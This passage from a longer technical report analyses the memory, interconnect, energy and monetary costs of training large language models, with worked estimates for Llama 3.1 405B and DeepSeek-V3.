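The proof divides the computation into segments of $2M$ reads. During a segment, the chip has access to at most $3M$ numbers: the $M$ already in fast memory and the $2M$ it reads. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ of these numbers come from the three matrices, a theorem from geometry limits the chip to $\sqrt{abc}$ different multiplications in that segment. This limit is highest, at $M^{3/2}$, when $M$ numbers come from each matrix. The $n^3$ multiplications therefore need at least about $n^3/M^{3/2}$ segments of $2M$ reads each, or $2n^3/\sqrt{M}$ reads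 in total.

For 16-bit numbers, the bound allows at most $\sqrt{M}/2$ operations per byte. Reaching 295 requires fast memory that holds about 350,000 numbers, or 0.7 megabytes, which fits easily on a modern processor. Because the bound grows with the square root of $M$, if arithmetic becomes twice as fast and the main memory doesn't, the fast memory has to be four times as large to keep up.

Training can reuse data this way, unlike the attacks that Wiener found so costly. Shanks' method looks up entries at unpredictable places in a table and uses each one once, so a small fast memory hardly helps. Jaques' redesigned sieve is closer to matrix multiplication, because it groups related vectors and makes many comparisons each time it moves them.

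The bound also applies when many processors share the work. *Minimizing Communication in Numerical Linear Algebra*, by Ballard, Demmel and colleagues, gives it as the number of operations divided by the square root of the size of the fast memory, up to a constant. In a parallel machine, the fast memory is each processor's own memory, and the traffic is between processors. For $p$ processors, *Red-blue pebbling revisited* (2019) gives the bound as $n^3/(2\sqrt{2}\,p\sqrt{M}) - M$ numbers per processor.

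### Recomputing instead of storing

For a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, Rajbhandari and colleagues estimated that discarding activations and recomputing them cuts activation memory from 60 gigabytes to 8. The recomputation increases the number of operations per token by 33 per cent, from $6N$ to $8N$.

Korthikanti and colleagues reduced the extra computation by recomputing only the comparisons between tokens, which take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic. For GPT-3, this saves 70 per cent of the activation memory and adds 2.7 per cent to the operations. They also noticed that when several chips share a layer, each keeps a full copy of some activations. Dividing these among the chips saves more memory without adding to the traffic between them.

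The paper reports timings for one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model on eight A100s, NVIDIA's chip before the H100. The memory figures below come from the paper's formulas. This report adds the last column, which multiplies memory by time, as in full cost.

| Method | Activations per layer on each chip | Time per layer | Memory × time (store everything = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 1.33 GB | 19.6 ms | 100 |
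| Recompute everything | 0.10 GB | 27.2 ms | 11 |
| Recompute comparisons, divide the rest | 0.21 GB | 20.3 ms | 17 |

Selective recomputation is better than recomputing every activation whenever the activations it keeps fit in memory. Recomputing everything needs the least activation memory, but it occupies the chip for a third longer than the selective method, and all of the chip's memory is tied up for that time, whether it is full or not. On 2,240 A100s, the selective method raised utilisation for a 530-billion-parameter model from 42.1 to 54.2 per cent.

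### Dividing the model state among chips

In the simplest form of parallel training, every chip stores all 16 bytes per parameter but processes different text. Rajbhandari and colleagues removed the duplication by giving each chip a share of this data, a technique called sharding. Without sharding, a model with 7.5 billion parameters needs 120 gigabytes on every chip. With 64 chips, dividing the optimiser's data reduces this to 31 gigabytes, and dividing the gradients as well reduces it to 17. Neither step increases communication. Dividing the parameters too reduces the memory needed to 1.9 gigabytes per chip, but the chips then have to fetch parameters from one another as they need them, which increases communication by 50 per cent.

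Meta chose a point in between. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, each chip collected the parameters it needed for the forward pass and kept them for the backward pass, which used more memory but avoided fetching them again.

Sharding can even make training faster. When Rajbhandari and colleagues trained a 60-billion-parameter model on between 64 and 400 chips, doubling the number of chips more than doubled the speed. With more chips, each one stored a smaller share of the state, so it had room to process more text at once.

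### Moving data to slower memory

A server's ordinary memory is usually much larger than the memory on its AI chips. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) describes a system that keeps the optimiser's data, 12 of the 16 bytes per parameter, in ordinary memory. At each step, the AI chip sends gradients to the server's ordinary processor, which updates the parameters and sends the new ones back.

The link between the two memories is the bottleneck. *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (Yao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that this system kept the AI chip busy only 63 per cent of the time when training GPT-2. Without offloading, the chip was always busy more than 80 per cent of the time, so offloading took at least a quarter more chip time if the work was otherwise the same. The paper's own system lets the chip work directly on some data in the server's memory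 while other data are in transit. It was 1.32 times as fast on average, and up to 1.68 times as fast.

Offloading saves high-bandwidth memory by using ordinary server memory, which costs less per gigabyte, but it doesn't reduce the total memory needed. The full cost would still include the 12 bytes, which would be held in the server's memory for longer.

Ma and Patterson's approximate figures show that memory capacity and bandwidth can diverge widely. Dividing capacity by bandwidth gives the time needed to read the entire memory once.

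| Device | Capacity | Read bandwidth | Time to read everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 0.03 seconds |
| High-bandwidth flash stack (proposed) | 512 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 0.3 seconds |
| DDR5 module (ordinary server memory) | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 1.3 seconds |
| Flash card | 4,096 GB | 4 GB/s | 17 minutes |

High-bandwidth flash would suit a finished model, whose parameters don't change. It would work poorly for training, because flash wears out after a limited number of writes and training changes every parameter at every step.

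Cerebras and Groq filled their chips with very fast memory instead of using HBM, but language models soon became too large for this on-chip memory, and both companies had to add external memory.

### Has memory kept up with arithmetic?

In 2023, Epoch AI found that the arithmetic rate of AI chips had been doubling every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth had each doubled about every four years. At those rates, arithmetic grows about 20-fold in a decade, while memory capacity and bandwidth each grow five- or six-fold. The arithmetic figure covers only 32-bit operations, so it leaves out the large gains from 16-bit matrix units. Gholami and colleagues found a much wider gap over 20 years, in which the peak arithmetic rate of servers grew 60,000-fold and memory bandwidth grew 100-fold.

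Ma and Patterson expect the gap to keep growing. Their table of HBM generations suggests that recent progress has been faster than the older trend, though:

| Memory | Introduced | Bandwidth per stack | Maximum capacity per stack | NVIDIA chip | Stacks per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 128 GB/s | 4 GiB | – | – |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 307 GB/s | 8 GiB | V100 | 4 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 461 GB/s | 24 GiB | A100 | 5 |
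| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 GB/s | 24 GiB | H100 | 5 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,254 GB/s | 48 GiB | B100 | 8 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 GB/s | 64 GiB | R100 (Rubin) | 8 |

Multiplying the per-stack figures by the number of stacks gives a roughly fourfold rise in both bandwidth and maximum capacity per chip from the H100 to Rubin. The two memory generations are four years apart, so both quantities doubled about every two years. These figures are nominal, and actual products differ. For example, the H100 delivers 3.35 terabytes a second, but the table implies 4.1.

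For 16-bit arithmetic, the balance between computing speed and memory bandwidth has hardly changed lately. At the bandwidth given in the table, an H100 needs about 240 operations per byte to reach its peak. The B300, a later chip in the same generation as the B100, needs about 225 if it has the same memory bandwidth as the B100.

NVIDIA achieved part of this by fitting more stacks, and memory makers achieved part by raising the number of chips in each stack from four to 16. The capacity of individual memory chips has grown more slowly than it once did. It used to quadruple in three to six years, but quadrupling from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014 will take more than ten.

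### The energy cost of moving a byte

Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025) note in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* that, for many workloads, moving a byte can also take more energy than performing an operation. In a rough comparison based on Ma and Patterson's figures, an HBM4 stack draws about 40 watts while delivering 1,638 gigabytes a second, or 24 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per byte. Ordinary DDR5 memory uses about 235 picojoules per byte, and a flash card about 12,500.

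An H100 that draws 700 watts and does 400 trillion useful operations a second uses 1.75 picojoules per operation. That figure covers the whole chip, including its memory, so the arithmetic alone takes less. Reading one byte from HBM therefore takes at least as much energy as 14 operations, if the two generations of hardware are comparable.

In a matrix product with 1,500 operations per byte, memory access adds about 0.016 picojoules, or one per cent, to the energy of each operation. But when Llama 3.1 405B generates a token for a single user, reading its parameters takes about 20 joules, while the arithmetic takes at most 1.4 joules.

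Moving a byte takes less energy when the memory is closer to the processor. Ma and Patterson describe designs that put arithmetic units in the bottom layer of an HBM stack and would provide the same bandwidth for a third to a half of the power. Such a stack is harder to cool because it has less surface area, the same problem that led Jaques to prefer flat machines.

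## Interconnect: moving data between chips

An H100 reads its own memory at 3,350 gigabytes a second. It can send data to other chips in its server at 450 gigabytes a second, and to chips in other servers at 50. Each step outwards is seven to nine times slower, so a developer who spreads a run over thousands of chips tries to keep the heaviest traffic inside the server.

### Ways to split a run

With data parallelism, every copy of the model has its own chips and processes its own text. The copies have to combine their gradients once per step. If the developer also shards the parameters, the chips have to fetch each layer before using it. *FCDP* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counts three exchanges per layer in every step: one to collect the parameters for the forward pass, one to collect them again for the backward pass, and one to sum the gradients. Without sharding, the traffic is equivalent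 to two such exchanges, so sharding adds the 50 per cent that Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated.

Tensor parallelism, which splits the model within its layers, requires far more frequent exchanges. Each chip holds part of every matrix, so it computes only part of each result. The chips have to add up their partial results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, and they can't start the next calculation until they have the sums.

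Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers. One server computes the first block of layers and passes the results to the server that holds the next block. For each token, only one list of numbers crosses each boundary going forward, and one list of gradients comes back. The traffic is light, but the last server is idle until the first passage reaches it. With 16 servers and 16 passages per step, as in the Llama run, the simplest schedule would leave each server idle for nearly half the step. Developers shorten the wait by giving each server several small blocks instead of one large one, but this increases the number of crossings.

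In a mixture-of-experts model, the developer can also put different experts on different chips. Each chip then sends each of its tokens to the chips that hold that token's experts, and gets the results back. Engineers call this exchange an all-to-all because any chip may have data for any other.

Large runs combine several of these methods. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe the usual arrangement, in which tensor parallelism stays inside the server while pipeline and data parallelism use the slower network outside. The best combination depends on the links. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on chips with reduced NVLink bandwidth, so its engineers avoided tensor parallelism, spread the experts 64 ways, and limited how many servers each token could be sent to.

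### One step of the Llama run

To combine their gradients, the copies perform an all-reduce, after which every participant has the sum of everyone's numbers. One way to do this is to arrange $k$ chips in a ring and cut the gradient into $k$ pieces. In each round, every chip sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers to it. After $k-1$ rounds, each chip holds one finished piece of the sum. Another $k-1$ rounds pass the finished pieces around the ring. If the gradient takes up $G$ bytes, each piece takes up $G/k$, so each chip sends

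$$\frac{2(k-1)}{k}\,G$$

bytes. This is never more than twice the size of the gradient, however many chips take part.

Each of the 128 copies of Llama was spread over 128 chips, so each chip handled about 3.2 billion parameters and had to combine its gradients with those of the 127 chips handling the same parameters in the other copies. At four bytes each, these gradients take up 12.7 gigabytes. Each chip would send about twice that per step, or 25 gigabytes, which takes half a second at 50 gigabytes a second. Because Meta used sharding, the second half of the exchange could carry updated 16-bit parameters instead of 32-bit gradient sums, which reduces the total to 19 gigabytes.

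The same kind of arithmetic gives the traffic for the other two splits. Meta did not publish these totals. They follow from the model's size and the cluster's layout if every link runs at full speed and each server holds one continuous block of layers.

| Split | What each chip sends | How often | Link | Data per step | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within layers, 8 chips | Partial results | 4 times per layer for every passage | NVLink | 237 GB | 0.5 s |
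| By layers, 16 servers | Results and their gradients | Once each way for every passage | Network | 1 GB | 0.02 s |
| By data, 128 copies | Gradients and new parameters | Once per step | Network | 19 GB | 0.4 s |

Together, the transfers take about one second of a step that lasts a little over six seconds, and the chips can do some of them while computing. Sending just the partial results over the network between servers would take 4.7 seconds.

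This traffic is also far more orderly than the random memory requests that made wiring so expensive in Wiener's machines, because a chip in a ring sends only to its neighbour. One of Meta's pods held 24 copies of the model, so if the copies exchanged gradients in rings, only one copy in 24 had to send data out of the pod. This would require 1/24 of the capacity needed for full-speed traffic between pods, and Meta provided 1/7.

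An all-to-all is much closer to Wiener's random requests. If the experts are spread evenly over a cluster and the router can send tokens freely to any of them, about half the traffic has to cross from one half of the cluster to the other. DeepSeek reduced this traffic by limiting how many servers each token can be sent to.

### What slow links cost

Park and colleagues measured the network's effect by training the same 10-billion-parameter model, with full sharding, over three types of connection. The fastest was 100-gigabit InfiniBand with remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets network cards read and write another machine's memory without going through that machine's operating system. The second used the same InfiniBand link but sent the data through ordinary internet software. The third was 10-gigabit Ethernet.

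| Connection | Samples per second, 16 GPUs | Samples per second, 32 GPUs | Time to move 16 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s InfiniBand, RDMA | 14.1 | 23.2 | 0.95 s |
| 100 Gbit/s InfiniBand, internet software | 4.1 | 7.3 | 3.96 s |
| 10 Gbit/s Ethernet | 2.4 | 4.6 | 6.75 s |

Training a sample takes the same number of operations in all three cases, but the 16 GPUs spent 1.1 chip-seconds (chips multiplied by time) on each sample with RDMA and 6.7 with Ethernet. The two InfiniBand rows have the same nominal bandwidth, but their training speeds differ by a factor of more than three, so even a specification sheet that lists the network can be a poor guide to performance.

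Full sharding over only two to four servers puts heavy demands on the network, because all the parameters cross it twice per step. Park and colleagues reduced this traffic by keeping a copy of the collected parameters in each server's ordinary memory and reusing it in the backward pass. This made training all the parameters of 10- to 30-billion-parameter models up to 41 per cent faster. In full-cost terms, the method used more memory but occupied the other hardware for less time.

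Results from a well-built machine are much better. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on a Swiss supercomputer. The team tested strong scaling, which means adding chips while the job stays the same size. With the batch fixed at 16.8 million tokens, 4,096 chips reached about 80 per cent of the speed of perfect scaling. The run therefore used about 25 per cent more chip time per token than perfect scaling would have, for the same number of operations.

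### Small messages and slow participants

Coles and colleagues reached 80 per cent only after a good deal of repair work, and much of it had nothing to do with bandwidth. Every exchange has a fixed delay, however little data it carries. If each round of a ring takes an extra time $\alpha$ and the link carries $\beta$ bytes a second, an all-reduce takes about

$$2(k-1)\,\alpha + \frac{2(k-1)}{k}\,\frac{G}{\beta}$$

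With 128 chips and a delay of five microseconds per round, the first term is 1.3 milliseconds. The transfer itself takes only 0.04 milliseconds for one megabyte of gradients. If the Llama chips sent their 12.7 gigabytes of gradients in one-megabyte pieces, one after another, the all-reduces would take nearly 17 seconds instead of half a second. With 100-megabyte pieces, they would take about 0.7 seconds. Communication libraries use tree-shaped routes to reduce the number of rounds, but they can't remove the delay.

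The Apertus engineers found that their software was making many small exchanges of this kind, and fixed this by combining them into fewer, larger ones. They also traced a slowdown at large scale to a fault in the network software, which sent small control messages in the same class of traffic as bulk data. When the network was busy, the control messages got stuck behind the data.

Slow participants cause another kind of loss, because in synchronous training every chip waits for the last one to finish. The chance that at least one participant is late grows with the number of participants, an effect that Gopalan and Ali (2026) call synchronisation amplification in *When Scaling Fails*. If each server has a one in 10,000 chance of a delay in any given step, a run with 16 servers is delayed in about one step in 600. With the 2,048 servers of the Llama run, a delay affects nearly one step in five,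 and all 16,384 chips wait each time.

In *TRANSIT*, Kim, Satchanov and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, on 64 H100s in 16 servers, then reduced one server's link from 400 to 100 gigabits a second. This cut the cluster's total link capacity by less than 5 per cent but halved throughput.

Their own remedy was to use fewer chips. The job needed 64 H100s mainly because its data took up 4.3 terabytes, so they let the chips use the servers' ordinary memory as well. Across the models they tried, they could train on as few as half the chips and keep over 90 per cent of the throughput per chip. In some cases, removing 17 to 33 per cent of the chips increased the throughput of each remaining chip, because the chips communicated less. Adding chips to get more memory can therefore make the same computation take more chip-hours.

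### Training across several sites

The largest developers have begun to split training runs between data centres, mainly because no single site can supply enough power. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers usually place whole copies of the model at each site, so that only gradients have to travel between sites. Every 1,000 kilometres of distance adds about five milliseconds of delay.

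That delay is small compared with a six-second step, so bandwidth is the first concern. If Meta had divided the Llama run between two sites, each would have had to send the other 1.6 terabytes of 32-bit gradients per step. Spreading the transfer over the whole step would take about 2.1 terabits a second, the capacity of five or six of the links Meta used between servers. But the gradients aren't ready until near the end of the step. Sending them in half a second would take about 26 terabits a second, or 65 such links.

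Distance also slows recovery from lost data. Scazzariello and colleagues simulated two sites with 32 GPUs each and a delay of five milliseconds between them. A 250-megabyte gradient transfer arrived while eight chips at the destination were busy with an all-to-all. The switch's buffer overflowed, losing about 91 per cent of the transfer. The sender learned of the loss only after a long round trip, so the transfer took 32.5 milliseconds instead of 19.8. Such a delay holds up the whole all-reduce, which has to wait for its slowest transfer.

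To avoid losing data, the receiving switch would need room for everything already in transit. For a 400-gigabit link with a ten-millisecond round trip, that is 500 megabytes for each queue, more than ordinary switches have. Wiener's long wires needed extra components for the same reason. Scazzariello and colleagues proposed holding the overflow in separate machines near the destination. In their simulations, this shortened whole training steps by up to about 5 per cent.

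### Synchronising less often

A developer can also change the training method so that the sites send less data. In DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues proposed in 2023, several copies of the model train independently for $H$ steps. The developer then averages the changes in the copies' parameters, treats the average as a gradient, and uses it to update a shared model. Every copy restarts from the shared model. With $H = 100$, the two-site Llama run would need an average of about 21 gigabits a second instead of 2.1 terabits.

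The copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the final model worse. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measured this with $H = 30$ by tuning each method separately, then training models of seven sizes with both methods on the same amount of text. The table shows how much DiLoCo changed the loss, a measure of prediction error, compared with ordinary data parallelism.

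| Parameters | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty grows with the number of copies and shrinks as models get larger. Charles and colleagues predicted that two copies would do better than ordinary training above several billion parameters. They then trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, and DiLoCo had a lower loss than ordinary training with less than a hundredth of the traffic.

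Training a single copy with the occasional extra update saves no traffic, yet it did better than ordinary training at every size, so the extra update must itself help. Splitting the run made the model worse than that single copy in every case in the table.

Loss falls slowly as computation increases, so even a 1.1 per cent difference in loss can reflect a large difference in computation. Interpolating between the paper's results for ordinary training suggests that a developer could use it to match the eight-copy model of 2.4 billion parameters with about a fifth fewer operations. For four copies, the difference is about 5 per cent. A developer who uses many copies therefore does extra arithmetic to save on the network. An operation count includes the extra arithmetic but not the network savings, while full cost would include both.

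The original DiLoCo reduces the total traffic but not the peak, because all the parameters still move at once. A later version divides the model into fragments and sends them at different steps while training continues. In tests with a billion parameters, *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) reports a loss of 2.48, compared with 2.49 for both ordinary training and the original DiLoCo. In tests with up to 4 billion parameters, waiting 100 steps between exchanges instead of 30 made small models slightly worse, but the gap narrowed as models grew.

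In both versions, every copy still has to wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, removes that constraint. A central program collects fragments from whichever copies are ready, waits briefly for others if there is time, and gives more weight to copies that have processed more text. If a chip fails, only the copy using it has to stop.

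The Google team simulated failures in very large clusters and measured goodput, the share of the cluster's time that goes into useful training steps. Goodput for 2.4 million chips was 40 per cent when they worked as a single group, even when the group could carry on without its failed parts, and 86 per cent when they were split into 16 independent groups. The simulation assumed that each chip fails once a year. Meta's records work out to about one unexpected stop for every six years of chip time, so the simulated hardware was much less reliable than Meta's, and the advantage of independent groups at a given cluster size would probably be smaller in practice. The team's real experiments used only thousands of chips.

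### Training over the internet

Avraham and colleagues went much further and trained a model mostly on machines that volunteers connected over the internet. They trained Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens over 40 days in May and June 2026. Volunteers contributed 330 machines in total, about 60 at a time. Each machine needed a connection of at least 200 megabits a second, which is 2,000 times slower than the links between Meta's servers.

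The system divided the model into seven blocks of layers held on different volunteers' machines, so results had to cross the internet between blocks. The results for a passage of 4,096 tokens would normally be 671 megabits, which would take over three seconds to send on the slowest connections. The developers built the model so that these results could vary in only about 51 directions instead of 5,120, which made them 100 times smaller. Machines holding the same block averaged a different 5 per cent of their parameters every 20 steps, so they exchanged 400 times less data than if they had averaged every parameter at every step.

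For each unit of peak arithmetic capacity, the system processed 63 per cent as many tokens as a cluster of H100s training Llama 3.1 8B, so it needed about 1.6 times as much capacity to reach the same speed. The loss ended at 2.41. Over the first 27,000 of the 60,000 steps, it stayed slightly above that of a comparison run in a data centre, which covered only those steps. Both runs used the same compression and averaging, so comparing them shows the harm from unreliable machines but not from the compression. In smaller tests, Avraham and colleagues found that the compressed design did not slow learning.

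The run also depended on the company's own equipment. The company ran the first and last blocks, with about 30 per cent of the total arithmetic capacity, entirely on its data-centre machines and supplied four machines for each of the other blocks. The last block was the bottleneck, but the developers did not add machines there because more copies of the block would have drifted further apart.

Avraham and colleagues argue that slow links matter less for larger models, because doubling the length of each token's list of numbers doubles the traffic between blocks but quadruples the arithmetic within them. The argument is sound for the traffic they analyse, but the evidence comes from small runs. Training Pluralis-8B took 3.1 × 10²² operations, about 1/1,200 of the total for Llama 3.1 405B, and its whole pool of machines had the peak capacity of about 40 H100s. The largest DiLoCo model that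 Charles and colleagues trained took about 1.2 × 10²² operations.

### Measuring communication

Traversed edges per second (TEPS), the basis of the Graph500 supercomputer ranking, is one attempt to measure how well a machine moves data. The machine explores an enormous network of linked points scattered across its memory, and its score is the number of links it follows each second. A machine with fast arithmetic units but slow connections scores badly. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 essay series, discusses TEPS as a way to cover what peak FLOP/s leaves out, but recommends adjusting FLOP/s for utilisation and watching memory bandwidth more closely.

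TEPS has not replaced FLOP/s partly because it tests a different kind of communication from the one training mostly uses. Following a graph's edges requires many small requests to unpredictable locations, while chips in a training run mostly send large blocks of data to predetermined chips. TEPS also describes only the machine, since a planned training run has an operation count but no corresponding number of edges.

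Another measure, bisection bandwidth, is the rate at which one half of a machine can send data to the other half. One of Meta's pods, with 3,072 chips, can move about 77 terabytes a second between its halves. The full cluster has eight times as many chips and eight times the peak FLOP/s, but its bisection bandwidth is only about 88 terabytes a second because Meta economised on the top layer of switches. That would severely limit an all-to-all across the whole cluster but would hardly slow a gradient exchange arranged in rings. Because the same network can be fast enough for one model and too slow for another, a single communication score can't rank clusters for training in general.

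## What the parts cost in money

Prices put arithmetic, memory and links on a single scale, as in Amirazizi and Hellman's cost model. Money can substitute for full cost only if the price of each part stays roughly proportional to the amount of hardware in it.

### Making a chip

NVIDIA's B200, from the generation after the H100, reportedly sells for $30,000 to $40,000. It costs far less to make, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. The last row of the table is the total minus the other items.

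| Item | Cost in dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory, 192 GB | 2,900 | 45% |
| Advanced packaging | 1,100 | 17% |
| Chips lost in packaging | 1,000 | 16% |
| Logic dies | 900 | 14% |
| Power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing | 500 | 8% |

Each B200 has two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Together they cost less than a third as much as the memory. Packaging joins the dies and the memory stacks so closely that data can move between them at several terabytes a second.

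NVIDIA doesn't publish what it pays for these parts, so Epoch AI gave each uncertain input a plausible range and ran the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges. Memory costs 14 to 17 dollars per gigabyte, a range that changes the total by less than 600 dollars. The losses in packaging are harder to estimate. When a package fails its test, the factory can't recover the dies or the memory inside. If four packages in five pass, the 3,800 dollars' worth of dies and memory in each working chip effectively costs 4,750 dollars. But the share that passes could be from 65 to 95 per cent, and Epoch AI's range for the loss is 420 to 1,700 dollars.

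Epoch AI also estimated component costs for the AI chips designed by NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon, weighted by how many of each chip the companies produced. The table shows the widest ranges it gives, which assume that one component's cost is at one extreme and all the others are at the opposite extreme.

| Component | Share, early 2024 | Range | Share, late 2025 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
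| Memory | 52% | 42–62% | 63% | 54–73% |
| Logic | 14% | 10–20% | 13% | 9–19% |
| Packaging | 19% | 12–27% | 15% | 9–22% |
| Other parts | 15% | 11–21% | 10% | 7–12% |

Memory's share probably rose, although its two ranges overlap. If only the cost of memory is treated as uncertain, the share was 48 to 56 per cent in early 2024 and 60 to 67 per cent in late 2025. Total spending on components rose from about 22 billion dollars in 2024 to 52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about 20 billion of the increase.

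Memory's share is 63 per cent in this estimate but 45 per cent for the B200, and much of the gap probably comes from how Epoch AI counts failed packages. Its estimates for individual chips add the cost of failed packages to the cost of the memory and dies lost in them, while its B200 estimate lists that loss separately. Dividing the B200's loss between memory and dies in proportion to their cost would raise memory's share to 57 per cent. The rest of the gap may come from the mix of chips, since some have more memory per die than the B200.

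### From purchases to yearly costs

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs 38 billion dollars to build and 0.9 billion a year to run. The estimate comes from a model of a site that a large American cloud company owns and fills with NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 systems, which are racks of 72 chips each.

To compare a purchase with a yearly bill, an accountant spreads the price over the equipment's useful life and adds a return on the money tied up in it. If $d$ is the yearly return the owner requires and $n$ is the life in years, then

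$$\text{yearly cost} = \text{purchase price} \times \frac{d}{1-(1+d)^{-n}}$$

The same formula gives the equal yearly repayments on a loan. Epoch AI uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and network equipment, and 0.13 for the building, which lasts longer. A required return of 6.4 per cent and a life of five years, for example, would give 0.24. At the same return, a life of three years would give 0.38 and seven years would give 0.18.

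Spread out this way, the data centre costs about 8.5 billion dollars a year. Servers account for 60 per cent of that, or 5.1 billion, which implies a purchase price of about 21 billion. Electricity costs about 590 million dollars a year, or 7 per cent of the total, assuming that the computers draw 71 per cent of their maximum power on average, that cooling and other equipment add 14 per cent, and that a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents.

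The yearly cost rises to about 13 billion dollars if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to about 7 billion if it lasts seven. A run that occupied the whole site for three months would cost 3.3 billion dollars with the three-year lifetime and 1.8 billion with the seven-year one, even though it would use the same machines for the same time.

An earlier breakdown by Cottier and colleagues covers training runs up to 2023. On average, AI chips made up 44 per cent of the cost of hardware and energy for a run. The rest of the server made up 29 per cent, the network between servers 17 per cent and energy 9 per cent. These shares leave out the building and its staff, so they can't be compared directly with the 60 per cent for servers in the newer model. They also rest on simple assumptions. One is that the network is always 19 per cent of the price of a cluster, so the breakdown can't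 show whether that share needs to be higher for larger clusters.

Researchers' pay is a major cost too. Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of four models, including GPT-4, counting experiments as well as the final run. With pay in company shares included, staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the total and hardware for 47 to 64 per cent.

### Three prices for the Llama run

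Meta has not published what it cost to train Llama 3.1 405B, but outsiders can estimate the cost in several ways from market prices and the 30.84 million chip-hours the training used.

The simplest method is to multiply the chip-hours by a rental price. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys the rental market, includes a price history for the H100 in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. In the second quarter of 2024, shortly before Meta released the model, an H100 cost 2.20 to 2.50 dollars an hour on a one-year contract. At those prices, the run would have cost 68 to 77 million dollars.

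Meta used its own cluster, however, so it paid no rent. Cottier and colleagues recommend a different method for developers who own their hardware, which is to estimate how much value the hardware lost during the run. They assume that hardware loses 28 per cent of its value each year because newer chips do more for the same money. For a run much shorter than a year, this gives

$$\text{cost} \approx \text{value per chip at the start} \times \text{chip-years} \times 0.32$$

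The factor is 0.32 instead of 0.28 because the value falls fastest at the start of each year. A typical market price for an H100 is 30,000 dollars. Cottier and colleagues multiply the chip price by 1.64 to include the rest of the server and by 1.23 to include the network, which gives about 60,500 dollars per chip. If the run began in March 2024, 18 months after the H100 became available, that value had fallen to about 37,300 dollars by then. The run took 3,520 chip-years, so with the factor of 0.32 the hardware lost about 42 million dollars of its value. Electricity for the chips would add about 2 million dollars at the prices in Epoch AI's model.

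Buying the cluster is far more expensive. At 60,500 dollars per chip, including servers and network, 16,384 chips cost about 990 million dollars, not counting the building.

| Method | Cost in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Rent, on one-year contracts | 68–77 |
| Value the hardware lost during the run | 42 |
| Purchase of the whole cluster | 990 |

Cottier and colleagues found a similar spread for GPT-4, which cost about 40 million dollars by the depreciation method but needed 800 million dollars' worth of hardware. Across the models they studied, costs based on rental prices were about twice as high as those based on depreciation. Rent also has to cover the provider's building, staff and profit.

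Epoch AI's data centre cost model gives another check. An earlier version, based on H100 servers, put the yearly cost at 10.8 million dollars per megawatt. If a server with eight chips draws 10 kilowatts, Meta's 2,048 servers would need about 20 megawatts, and the run's share of the yearly cost would be about 48 million dollars. This figure includes the building and its staff and falls between the depreciation and rental estimates.

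Rent and depreciation resemble full cost because both multiply the price of hardware by the time a run occupies it. The purchase price would be 990 million dollars whether the run took a day or a year, so it is a good measure of the money a developer needs to start but a poor measure of what one run uses.

### DeepSeek-V3's 5.6 million dollars

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, it reported that training had cost about $5.6 million. That figure covered only the chip-hours for one training run, but many people compared it with the billions that American companies were spending on AI.

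The company multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by a rental price of 2 dollars an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. The price was realistic, since one-year H100 contracts cost 1.90 to 2.10 dollars an hour at the end of 2024, according to SemiAnalysis' price history.

The hours are plausible too. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours from the size of the model and its training text. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the $6ND$ rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

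Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 11.6 times as many operations and 11.1 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek's run, so Meta and DeepSeek got nearly the same amount of useful arithmetic from each chip-hour. DeepSeek's run was cheaper mainly because its model uses far fewer parameters for each token. At $2 per chip-hour, the Llama run would have cost $62 million.

DeepSeek stated that its figure left out earlier research and experiments. The Interconnects newsletter article *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* estimates that experiments for pre-training took two to four times as much computation as the reported run, which would have added 11 to 22 million dollars at the same rental price. The article estimates the company's total costs, including staff and all its chips, at around 500 million dollars a year.

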